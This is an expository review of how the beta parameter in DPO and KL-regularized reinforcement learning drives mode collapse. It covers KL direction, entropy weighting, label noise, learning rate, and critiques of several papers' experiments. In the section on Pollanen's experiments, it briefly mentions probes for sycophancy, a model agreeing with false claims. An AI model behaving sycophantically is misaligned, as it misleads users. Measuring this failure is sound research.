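In mode collapse, a model keeps giving nearly the same answer to a prompt, though each answer may read well on its own. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The two stories they print are well formed, but both are about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. Degenerate text is visibly broken in a single sample, but a judge who sees one answer per prompt can't detect mode collapse. To find it, researchers have to compare several answers to the same prompt.

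### How slight differences in reward become near-certainty

Dividing the closed-form optimum for one response by the same formula for another removes the normalising sum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The last column of the table is the exponential of the policy's entropy, which is 3 when all three responses are equally likely and 1 when the policy always gives the same one.

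| Beta | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.0 | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 4 × 10^−42 % | 1.0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5 per cent of annotators prefer the first response to the second. The annotators are close to indifferent, yet at a beta of 0.01 the ideal policy gives the first response 22,000 times as often as the second.

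Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 mainly removes the bad response, which is what preference training is meant to do. Lowering it further to 0.01 removes a response that annotators like almost as much as the best one. Entropy falls in both cases, so a drop in entropy doesn't by itself mean that the model has lost good responses.

Every response keeps some probability at any positive beta, but that probability can be too small for the response to appear in practice. At a beta of 0.01, the second response in the table would turn up about once in 22,000 samples, and nobody will ever sample the third. Nonzero probability is therefore weak support for the conclusion that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws from it, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

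The formula divides the rewards by beta, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that when beta is 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another. Developers choose the scale of the rewards in reinforcement learning, whereas in DPO it depends on how consistent the annotators are.

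Slocum and colleagues treat this effect as a problem of representation. In their example, a survey on reducing income inequality finds 55 per cent support for one proposal and 20, 15 and 10 per cent for three others. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and pairwise preferences follow these shares, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 gives the most popular answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

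They overstate the argument when they extend it to synonyms, writing that the ideal policy would choose one of two words nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference. If people preferred one word 52.5 per cent of the time and the reference model gave both words equal probability, the policy would choose the preferred word 73 per cent of the time at a beta of 0.1. It would choose that word nearly all the time only at a beta close to 0.01, the bottom of the range they call typical.

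### When rewards are equal

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor in their probability ratio is 1, so the ratio is the same under the ideal policy as under the reference, whatever beta is. For example, if the reference is 15 times as likely to produce one correct proof as another with the same reward, so is the ideal policy, whether beta is 10 or 0.001.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, lowering beta can at first increase variety. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The ideal policy makes them equally likely when

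$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.75}{5.95 - 4.05} \approx 0.13$$

At a beta of 0.5, the common response is still 4 times as likely as the rare one. At 0.05, the rare one is 22 times as likely as the common one. Variety between the two is therefore greatest at some beta between these values.

The beta at which variety disappears also depends on how spread out the reference distribution is. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyses a reference made of several Gaussian clusters, with a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target point. If the reward has weight $\lambda$ and each cluster has standard deviation $\sigma_0$, each cluster's centre has moved halfway to the target when beta falls to $2\lambda\sigma_0^2$. Wider clusters therefore converge on the target at a larger beta.

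### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

Many researchers blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty in RLHF, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL. It heavily penalises a policy for writing something the reference almost never writes, but not for dropping one of the reference's usual responses. The forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, so it heavily penalises a policy for dropping any of the usual ones. This is why the reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering.

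Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use this explanation in *Beyond Reverse KL* to motivate DPO variants with other divergences. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) apply it to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The relevant divergence there is the reverse KL from the policy to the ideal policy, because maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising it.

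GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook picture comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks. A flexible enough policy can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. If the target has only one peak, the policy will collapse with either divergence.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of two by minimising the reverse KL. Even in this simple case, the fitted Gaussian spread across both peaks instead of concentrating on one, which is what the textbook picture predicts.

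Swapping the penalty for a forward KL also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its ideal policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses in the earlier example, this formula gives the following probabilities.

| Beta, forward KL penalty | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.0 |
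|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 3% | 0.3% |

The policy collapses under both the reverse and forward KL penalties, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues. But variety disappears much more slowly under the forward KL as beta falls, because at small betas the odds against a worse response grow in proportion to $1/\beta$ rather than exponentially. Equally good responses keep their reference ratio under both penalties, so the forward KL doesn't add variety among them.

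### What reinforcement learning runs show

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The closed-form optimum explains at most part of this result. Both answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy should keep the starting model's ratio between them. The runs that collapsed to 2 must have moved away from that ratio, so something in training, such as chance imbalances that grow from one update to the next, probably contributes to the collapse.

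*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) partly reconciles the two sides. When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the ideal policy approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers as beta falls, so it keeps the variety of those answers. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution and so end up with a different one.

In one of Dymetman's examples, one policy is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the starting model's balance among correct answers. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives a single answer 88 per cent of the time. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence is about 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher on the penalised objective whenever beta is below about 0.064. In this account, collapse requires both a small beta and a model that can't reach the ideal policy.

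Kruszewski and colleagues provide the best evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters in practice. They kept the target fixed, as the starting model restricted to correct answers, and varied the divergence used to train toward it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested it on 200 others. Models trained with divergences close to the forward KL solved more of the problems within 256 attempts, while those trained with divergences close to the reverse KL succeeded more often on a single attempt. The gain in variety therefore came with lower single-attempt accuracy.

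That trade-off may not be worthwhile when only one answer is correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties in training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The reverse KL gave better results, and the researchers suggest that the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

Another remedy, MARA (GX-Chen and colleagues), changes the reward by adding $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for a good but rare response $y$, where $z$ is a common good response. The closed-form optimal policy divides the reward by beta and exponentiates it, so this bonus becomes a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which cancels the reference model's higher probability for $z$. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to write one of two equally good proofs as the other, the rarer proof gets a bonus of about 2.7 times beta, and the optimal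 policy writes both equally often.

In the number task, MARA matched the rewards of ordinary training with more variety, but its results in open-ended chat were less clear. With Qwen3-1.7B and a reverse KL penalty, MARA scored 15.4 on the training reward, against 15.6 for RLOO, a standard algorithm. It produced 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.88 for RLOO, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.24. The forward-KL version produced 4.62 with a similar training reward.

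*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Without a KL penalty, the ideal probabilities are then proportional to the rewards, so rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0 give probabilities of 53, 47 and 0 per cent. With a KL penalty, beta only sets how strongly the reference model pulls the policy away from these proportions.

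These results don't necessarily apply to DPO. DPO has the same closed-form optimum, but its gradient comes from fixed pairs rather than the policy's own samples, so an imperfect policy may approach the optimum differently.

### Other divergences in DPO

None of the DPO experiments described here measures how the variety of responses changes when only beta changes. Wang and colleagues compared betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, but on calibration error, which grew less during training at larger betas. That fits the idea that a small beta makes a model overconfident, but calibration on preference pairs doesn't measure how varied the model's answers are.

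They compare the diversity of responses under different divergence penalties. If $u$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the implicit reward is $\beta \log u$ under reverse KL, $-\beta/u$ under forward KL, and $\beta \log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ under Jensen-Shannon, which lies between the two KL directions.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures how much the samples overlap in wording, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

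| Penalty | Preference accuracy (per cent) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (standard DPO) | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha-divergence, 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The model trained with the forward KL gave the most varied responses but lost 13 points of accuracy, leaving it only about 4 points above chance. Its responses may have been more varied simply because it learned less from the preferences and stayed closer to its varied starting point.

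One reason to suspect this is the form of the loss. Suppose that at a beta of 0.1, training has left the chosen response's probability unchanged and lowered the rejected response's log-probability by 5 nats. The implicit reward margin is 0.5 in standard DPO but 14.7 with the forward KL, so the forward KL loss on this pair is already close to zero. With the same beta, the two runs therefore stop at very different points. To separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of its strength, the researchers would have needed to tune beta for each divergence and compare models of equal accuracy.

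The Jensen-Shannon penalty barely reduced accuracy. It caps the implicit reward at $\beta \log 2$, so making a chosen response even more probable soon does little to lower the loss. GPT-4 also preferred this model's answers to those of standard DPO on MT-Bench. However, the gain in variety was tiny, and at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4 the model's self-BLEU was slightly worse than that of standard DPO. The forward KL kept its advantage at both temperatures.

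### Separating entropy from the pull of the reference

The reverse KL penalty combines two terms:

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ rewards variety, and the second term rewards responses that are likely under the reference. Beta weights both equally. Omura and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, $\kappa\beta$, where a $\kappa$ of 1 is standard DPO. The ideal policy becomes

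$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/\kappa} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\kappa\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss needs only a small change, which is to multiply the policy's log-probability gap, but not the reference's, by $\kappa$.

Unlike beta, $\kappa$ changes the ratio between the probabilities of equally good responses. A ratio of 15 to 1 in the reference model becomes about 4 to 1 when $\kappa$ is 2 and about 30 to 1 when it is 0.8.

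Omura and colleagues mostly used values below 1 to get a sharper policy. They trained Mistral-7B with a published recipe and measured variety at a temperature of 1. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are in per cent.

| Kappa | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.252 | 0.690 | – |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.293 | 0.652 | – |
| 1 (standard DPO) | 1.32 | 0.326 | 0.633 | 26.4 ± 1.8 |
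| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.364 | 0.590 | 28.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.391 | 0.574 | 28.7 ± 1.2 |

All three diversity measures change steadily with $\kappa$, so the entropy weight does control diversity. A sharper policy raised mathematics scores by about as much as the reported spread. Scores on code generation and instruction following also rose by one or two points at the best settings. These runs don't show what lowering beta would do, since a smaller $\kappa$ also sharpens the reference.

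Slocum and colleagues moved $\kappa$ in the other direction. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF with beta fixed at 0.1, then compared 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. People usually get more variety from a finished model by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution at each token separately. This soon produces nonsense in long answers. If an out-of-place token has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing at each step, 63 per cent of 200-token answers will contain at least one.

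A larger $\kappa$ instead flattens the ideal distribution over whole responses, so better responses stay more likely than worse ones. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, increasing $\kappa$ gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature. It also beat sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens on six of the nine. This is good evidence that the method keeps more quality at equal diversity than changes to sampling.

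The comparison leaves out standard DPO with a larger beta. Setting aside the influence of the reference, the ideal policy needs an entropy weight of 1 to reproduce the annotators' split, and standard DPO has that weight at a beta of 1. With beta at 0.1, this requires a $\kappa$ of 10, which raises the reference probabilities to the power of 0.1. A response that the reference makes 22,000 times less likely than another then starts out only 2.7 times less likely. The reference therefore does little to discourage strange text, which may be one reason quality falls when $\kappa$ is large. Standard DPO with a beta of 1 doesn't flatten the reference probabilities, although training might then barely change the policy.

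Greater variety helped most when a model had many attempts at a hard problem. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and drew 128 answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems. With a larger $\kappa$, the model solved 10 per cent more of the hard problems than with standard DPO, and 4 per cent more than with DPO at a higher temperature. Only some of the 200 problems were hard, so these differences come from a small sample. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best.

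## Why the best beta differs between models, data and training set-ups

The best beta for DPO can vary more than thirtyfold even when one research group does all the training. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned DPO and seven other preference losses on six combinations of model and data. The table shows their best settings for DPO and for SimPO, a related loss that averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens and has no reference model.

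| Model and training data | DPO beta | DPO learning rate | SimPO beta | SimPO beta divided by DPO beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 7 × 10^−7 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 1 × 10^−6 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 1 × 10^−6 | 1 | 333 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 3 × 10^−7 | 2 | 400 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 20 | 200 |
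| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 3 × 10^−7 | 20 | 400 |

Beta has to match the unit in which the loss measures the margin, and its best value also depends on the labels, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Much of the variation in the best beta may therefore have little to do with how far each model should move from its reference.

### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of tokens. If both responses have $n$ tokens, this turns a margin of $\Delta$ into $\Delta/n$, and the loss stays the same only if beta grows by the same factor:

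$$\beta_{\text{averaged}} = n\,\beta_{\text{summed}}$$

For 250-token responses, a beta of 0.02 on summed log-probabilities is equivalent to a beta of 5 on averaged ones. The two losses have identical gradients, so the learning rate can stay the same.

Copying a beta between summed and averaged log-probabilities without converting it can ruin a run. In this example, a beta of 5 is 250 times too large for summed log-probabilities, and the policy would barely move before the pairs saturated. A beta of 0.02 on averaged log-probabilities is equivalent to 0.00008 on summed ones, so beta times Delta would reach 1 only when Delta is 12,500 nats, and saturation would place almost no limit on the policy.

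The conversion is only approximate when the two responses differ in length. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a 400-token chosen response by 12 nats and that of a 100-token rejected response by 6 nats. Delta is −6 nats, so by ordinary DPO's measure the pair has moved the wrong way. Per token, the chosen response has lost 0.03 nats and the rejected one 0.06, so the length-normalised margin is positive.

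Length normalisation also changes how the loss treats pairs of different lengths. With averaged log-probabilities, a beta of 5 acts like a beta of 0.1 on summed log-probabilities for a pair of 50-token responses and like 0.005 for a pair of 1,000-token responses, so no single beta on summed log-probabilities can reproduce the effect across lengths.

Response length affects the best beta even without normalisation. If training separates the chosen and rejected responses by 0.1 nats per token, Delta is 5 nats for 50-token responses and 100 nats for 1,000-token ones. At a summed beta of 0.05, the sigmoid weight is 0.44 for the short pair and 0.007 for the long one. Datasets with long responses should therefore tend to favour smaller betas. The results for Llama 3.2 3B fit this, since its best beta was 0.05 on short summaries and 0.01 on UltraFeedback's longer answers, although the tasks also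 differed.

The last column of the table is a rough check on the conversion. If DPO and SimPO differed only in units, the ratio of their best betas would be close to the typical response length in tokens. Ratios of 100 to 400 are plausible lengths for chat answers and worked solutions. The ratio of 10 for summaries is probably too low, since even a one- or two-sentence summary usually has more than 10 tokens.

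The check is imprecise because neighbouring betas in the DPO sweep differed by up to a factor of five. SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$, where $m$ is the policy's own gap in average log-probability and $\gamma$ is a target that the scaled gap has to exceed. In the mathematics runs, 20 was also the largest SimPO beta that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so the best value may be higher. The conversion can give a starting point of the right order of magnitude, but a developer still needs to tune around it.

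### Noise in the labels

Beta also depends on how consistently annotators choose, because it equals $\lambda/s_a$, the weight of the KL penalty divided by Kruzhilov's scale for the randomness in their choices. This ratio comes from substituting the ideal policy's reward difference, $r_w - r_l = \lambda\Delta$, into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{s_a}\right) = \sigma\left(\frac{\lambda}{s_a}\,\Delta\right)$$

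Preference data can't separate the two parts of this ratio. If all the rewards, $\lambda$ and $s_a$ were ten times larger, the annotators would make the same choices with the same probabilities, and the ideal policy would be the same because it depends on the rewards only through $r/\lambda$. Asking more people about each pair would give a better estimate of $(r_w - r_l)/s_a$, but not of the reward difference or the noise separately. The penalty weight depends on the developer rather than the annotators, since it expresses how much reward the developer will give up to keep the policy near the reference.

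Labels can show how noisy one group of annotators is relative to another. Suppose 75 per cent of one group prefer the chosen response, but only 63.4 per cent of a second group do. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.55, so if both groups value the responses equally, the second group's choices are twice as noisy. At a beta of 0.1, the ideal margin is 11 nats with the first group's labels and 5.5 with the second's. To get the same ideal policy from the second group's labels, a developer would have to halve beta to 0.05.

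This result assumes enough labels to estimate the annotators' split. With one label per pair, noise means that some individual labels are wrong, and the loss on each wrong label can keep falling as the margin grows in the wrong direction. A smaller beta lets the policy fit these mistakes further before the loss saturates. Noisy data may therefore need a larger beta in practice, the opposite of what the formula implies. The better choice depends on how easily the model can memorise single labels, and none of the sweeps described here varied label noise while keeping everything else fixed.

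Some noise also has the wrong shape for beta to correct. If annotators click the wrong button on 10 per cent of all pairs, a clear preference with log-odds of 4 falls to 2.05, while a weak one with log-odds of 0.5 falls only to 0.40. The first has lost half its strength and the second about a fifth, so no single change in beta can restore both. cDPO, one of the variants that Kruzhilov compares, has a separate parameter $\varepsilon$ for the share of flipped labels. Its gradient with respect to Delta is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon))$, which is zero at

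$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Unlike ordinary DPO, cDPO has a finite target even for a pair with only one label. When beta and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, that target is 22 nats.

### Learning rate and length of training

A policy can stop moving because its preference pairs have saturated, meaning they contribute almost no gradient, or because the run has ended. Beta controls how far the policy moves before the pairs saturate, while the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it could move without saturation. The best beta therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

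The step formula for Adam can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a model gives its best answers when Delta reaches 100 nats, and that the standard learning rate would take Delta to 500 nats if the gradient never shrank. The table gives the beta at which the run ends with Delta at 100 nats.

| Learning rate relative to the standard | Beta that ends the run at 100 nats |
|---|---|
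| 3 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.035 |
| 1/3 | 0.015 |
| 1/4 | 0.008 |
| 1/5 | close to 0 |
| below 1/5 | none |

Cutting the learning rate to a third of the standard value reduces the best beta by more than half. Below a fifth of the standard rate, the run ends before Delta reaches 100 nats, however small beta is. In this formula, changing the number of steps has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so a beta that suits one pass through a dataset may be too small for three. A sweep over beta at a single learning rate finds the best beta only for that rate.

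Gorbatovski and colleagues varied both beta and the learning rate. For the chat experiments, they fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, then trained it for one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128, which took about 480 steps. They tested six DPO betas from 0.001 to 0.1, with four learning rates for Mistral and three for the Llama models. They left out the lowest rate for Llama because DPO's scores were already getting worse as the learning rate fell.

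On UltraFeedback, both Llama models did best at the highest learning rate tested and Mistral did best at the lowest, so the best settings for any of them may lie outside the range tested. At Llama 3.1 8B's best beta of 0.003, a Delta of 100 nats still leaves a sigmoid weight of 0.43, so the length of the run may have limited this model more than saturation did. With a higher learning rate, a larger beta might have worked best.

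Mistral's best beta was nearly as small as Llama's, but its best learning rate was less than a third of Llama's. Either Mistral needed a smaller change, or each step changed it more. We can't tell which from the best settings alone.

A very small best beta may not be a precise optimum. ORPO, another length-normalised loss, replaces each log-probability with the log-odds of producing the response. On mathematics, its best beta was 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 20 for SimPO on the same model and data. At 0.001, even a gap of 10 nats per token leaves the sigmoid at 0.4975, so saturation has almost no influence. Under Adam, betas of 0.0005 and 0.005 should then give nearly the same run. ORPO therefore seems to have done well without saturation, and the exact value of 0.001 may be due to chance.

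### How tuning changes comparisons between losses

Beta isn't comparable between losses either. For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the best values ranged from 0.0003 for two losses to 1 for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also compared the losses by the KL divergence they produced. For each beta, they kept the run with the learning rate that scored best on AlpacaEval 2, then used these runs to find the highest score each loss reached at a given divergence.

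On these quality-KL fronts, pairwise losses reached higher scores than pointwise ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, while pointwise losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. At large betas, DPO starts near zero divergence from the reference model, but losses based on odds don't, because they don't use the reference model.

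Tuning beta often mattered more than choosing a loss. In the summarisation experiment, the win rate of a pointwise loss called ASFT was 43.4 percentage points higher when the researchers tuned beta than when they fixed it at 1, and ORPO's was 7.0 points higher. After tuning, all eight losses had win rates between 87.2 and 92.6 per cent. If researchers tune a new loss carefully but take DPO's beta from another paper, the new loss's apparent advantage can therefore come mainly from the tuning.

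With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses still scored higher than the pointwise ones after tuning. They scored 19.0 to 21.5 per cent on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while the pointwise losses scored 13.5 to 17.3. Each score has a confidence interval of about two points either way. DPO scored lowest of the pairwise losses, at 19.0, but its interval overlapped with that of SimPO, which scored highest. With Llama 3.2 3B, the two groups' scores were too close to tell which was better.

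The researchers chose each best setting from 18 or more DPO runs per model, using the same benchmarks they report. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the reported peaks somewhat too high. The best beta is also uncertain, because a neighbouring value could score highest if the sweep were repeated.

### Mathematics and chat

DPO's best betas for mathematics were 0.1 and 0.05, at least five times any of its best values on UltraFeedback. Response length can't explain this, because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, and its best beta also rose, from 1 or 2 to 20. IPO's best beta was 0.001 for all three models trained on UltraFeedback, which sets a target margin of 500 nats, and 0.05 for the smaller Qwen model on mathematics, which sets a target of 10 nats.

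These losses all worked best with a tighter limit on the margin in mathematics than in chat, while ORPO showed the opposite pattern. The mathematics experiments used Qwen models and the chat experiments used Llama and Mistral, so the difference could come from the model family instead of the task. One would have to train the same model on both datasets to separate the two effects.

### One recipe on three model families

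In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Marco Pollanen used the same training recipe for Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, and tested each model at thirteen betas from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run used LoRA and trained on 800 preference pairs, with four pairs per step for 200 steps.

Pollanen tested the models with 14 short probes: three for logic, three for arithmetic, four for output format, two for negation and two for sycophancy (agreeing with false claims). The score is the average log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. The table shows Mistral's logic scores, the preference margin at the end of training and, in the last column, that margin divided by beta.

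| Beta | Logic score | Recorded margin | Recorded margin divided by beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 | 1,120 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 | 560 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 | 380 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 | 300 |
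| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 | 140 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

Pollanen describes a narrow band of beta values near 0.01 where Mistral's logic score becomes positive. The scores are too noisy to show that the band has sharp edges, which Pollanen compares to a phase transition. At a beta of 0.006, where the random seed mattered most, the scores from five runs had a standard deviation of about 0.13. In a separate test at 0.01, five runs averaged +0.29, whereas the run in the table scored +0.04. Pollanen acknowledges that the score's sign can change with the seed near the band and sometimes within it.

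A broad peak around 0.01 is more credible, because scores at both ends of the range are about 0.4 lower than in the middle. But each average comes from only three questions. At 0.01, the three scores were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so the average is positive only because of one easy syllogism. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, peaked at 0.02 instead.

The other two models showed no such band. At a beta of 0.01, the logic score was −0.95 for LLaMA and +1.08 for Qwen, though these scores partly reflect what each model could do before DPO. LLaMA's score stayed negative at betas of 0.006, 0.01 and 0.02 even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold. Qwen's scores changed gradually across the whole range of betas.

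Mistral's results also varied more between seeds. At a beta of 0.006, the variance of its logic score was 27 times that of LLaMA's. Pollanen attributes this to the model family, but both models used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for Mistral. In the larger experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, Mistral's best learning rate was less than a third of Llama 3.1 8B's.

### How far Pollanen's models moved

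A larger beta may have kept the model closer to the reference in Pollanen's experiments, although Pollanen calls it stronger "alignment pressure". The recorded margin seems to support Pollanen's description, since it was highest at the largest beta, but many training tools record beta times Delta. If the tool used here did, the last column of the table is Delta, which falls from about 3,000 nats at the smallest betas to 83 at the largest.

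The second interpretation fits the numbers better. If the recorded margin were Delta itself, beta times Delta would be at most 0.04 at betas up to 0.006, and the sigmoid would stay close to one half throughout. All these runs would then be almost identical under Adam, while under SGD Delta would grow roughly in proportion to beta, a twelvefold increase over the same range. The recorded margins differ nearly fivefold, which matches neither prediction.

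A Delta of 3,000 nats is also hard to believe. It would be several nats per token for most responses, and a model that had moved that far would probably struggle to write normal text. But Mistral's arithmetic score was about the same at a beta of 0.0005 (2.81) as at 0.1 (2.47). Measuring the KL divergence on sampled responses would show how far each model had moved.

One of Pollanen's main conclusions depends on whether the recorded margin includes beta. Across the 13 betas, LLaMA's logic score correlated at −0.91 with its recorded margin. Pollanen takes this to mean that optimising preferences harder damages reasoning. But if the margin includes beta and tends to rise with it, the same correlation could mean that logic was worst in the models that had moved least from the reference model.

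### Training at 0.02 before 0.01

Pollanen also tested whether a model's final performance depends on the betas it trained with earlier. He trained one group of Mistral models at a beta of 0.01 for 200 steps, and another at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The table shows the averages over five seeds.

| | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
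| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that a larger beta causes lasting damage, and advises against starting with a large beta and lowering it later. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps. Pollanen argues that the extra training makes its lower scores more striking, although longer DPO training can itself make a model worse. A third group, trained at a beta of 0.01 for 400 steps, would have shown whether the initial beta made any difference.

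The small sample is another weakness. For logic, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks and does not assume a normal distribution, gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs. The sycophancy score at a beta of 0.01 was +1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 here, so these probes can vary by more than the effects in the table.

### Fresh responses during training

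Online DPO creates preference pairs during training instead of using a fixed set. The model writes two responses to each prompt, a judge chooses the better one, and the trainer updates the model on that pair. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this method to train Qwen3 models to write stories, and tested betas of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002.

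A separate "gold" judge compared the resulting stories, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The highest rating was 357 at a beta of 0.1 and 1,122 at 0.002, a gap that on the usual Elo scale means winning about 99 per cent of comparisons. The smallest beta clearly did best, although a smaller beta wasn't always better, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

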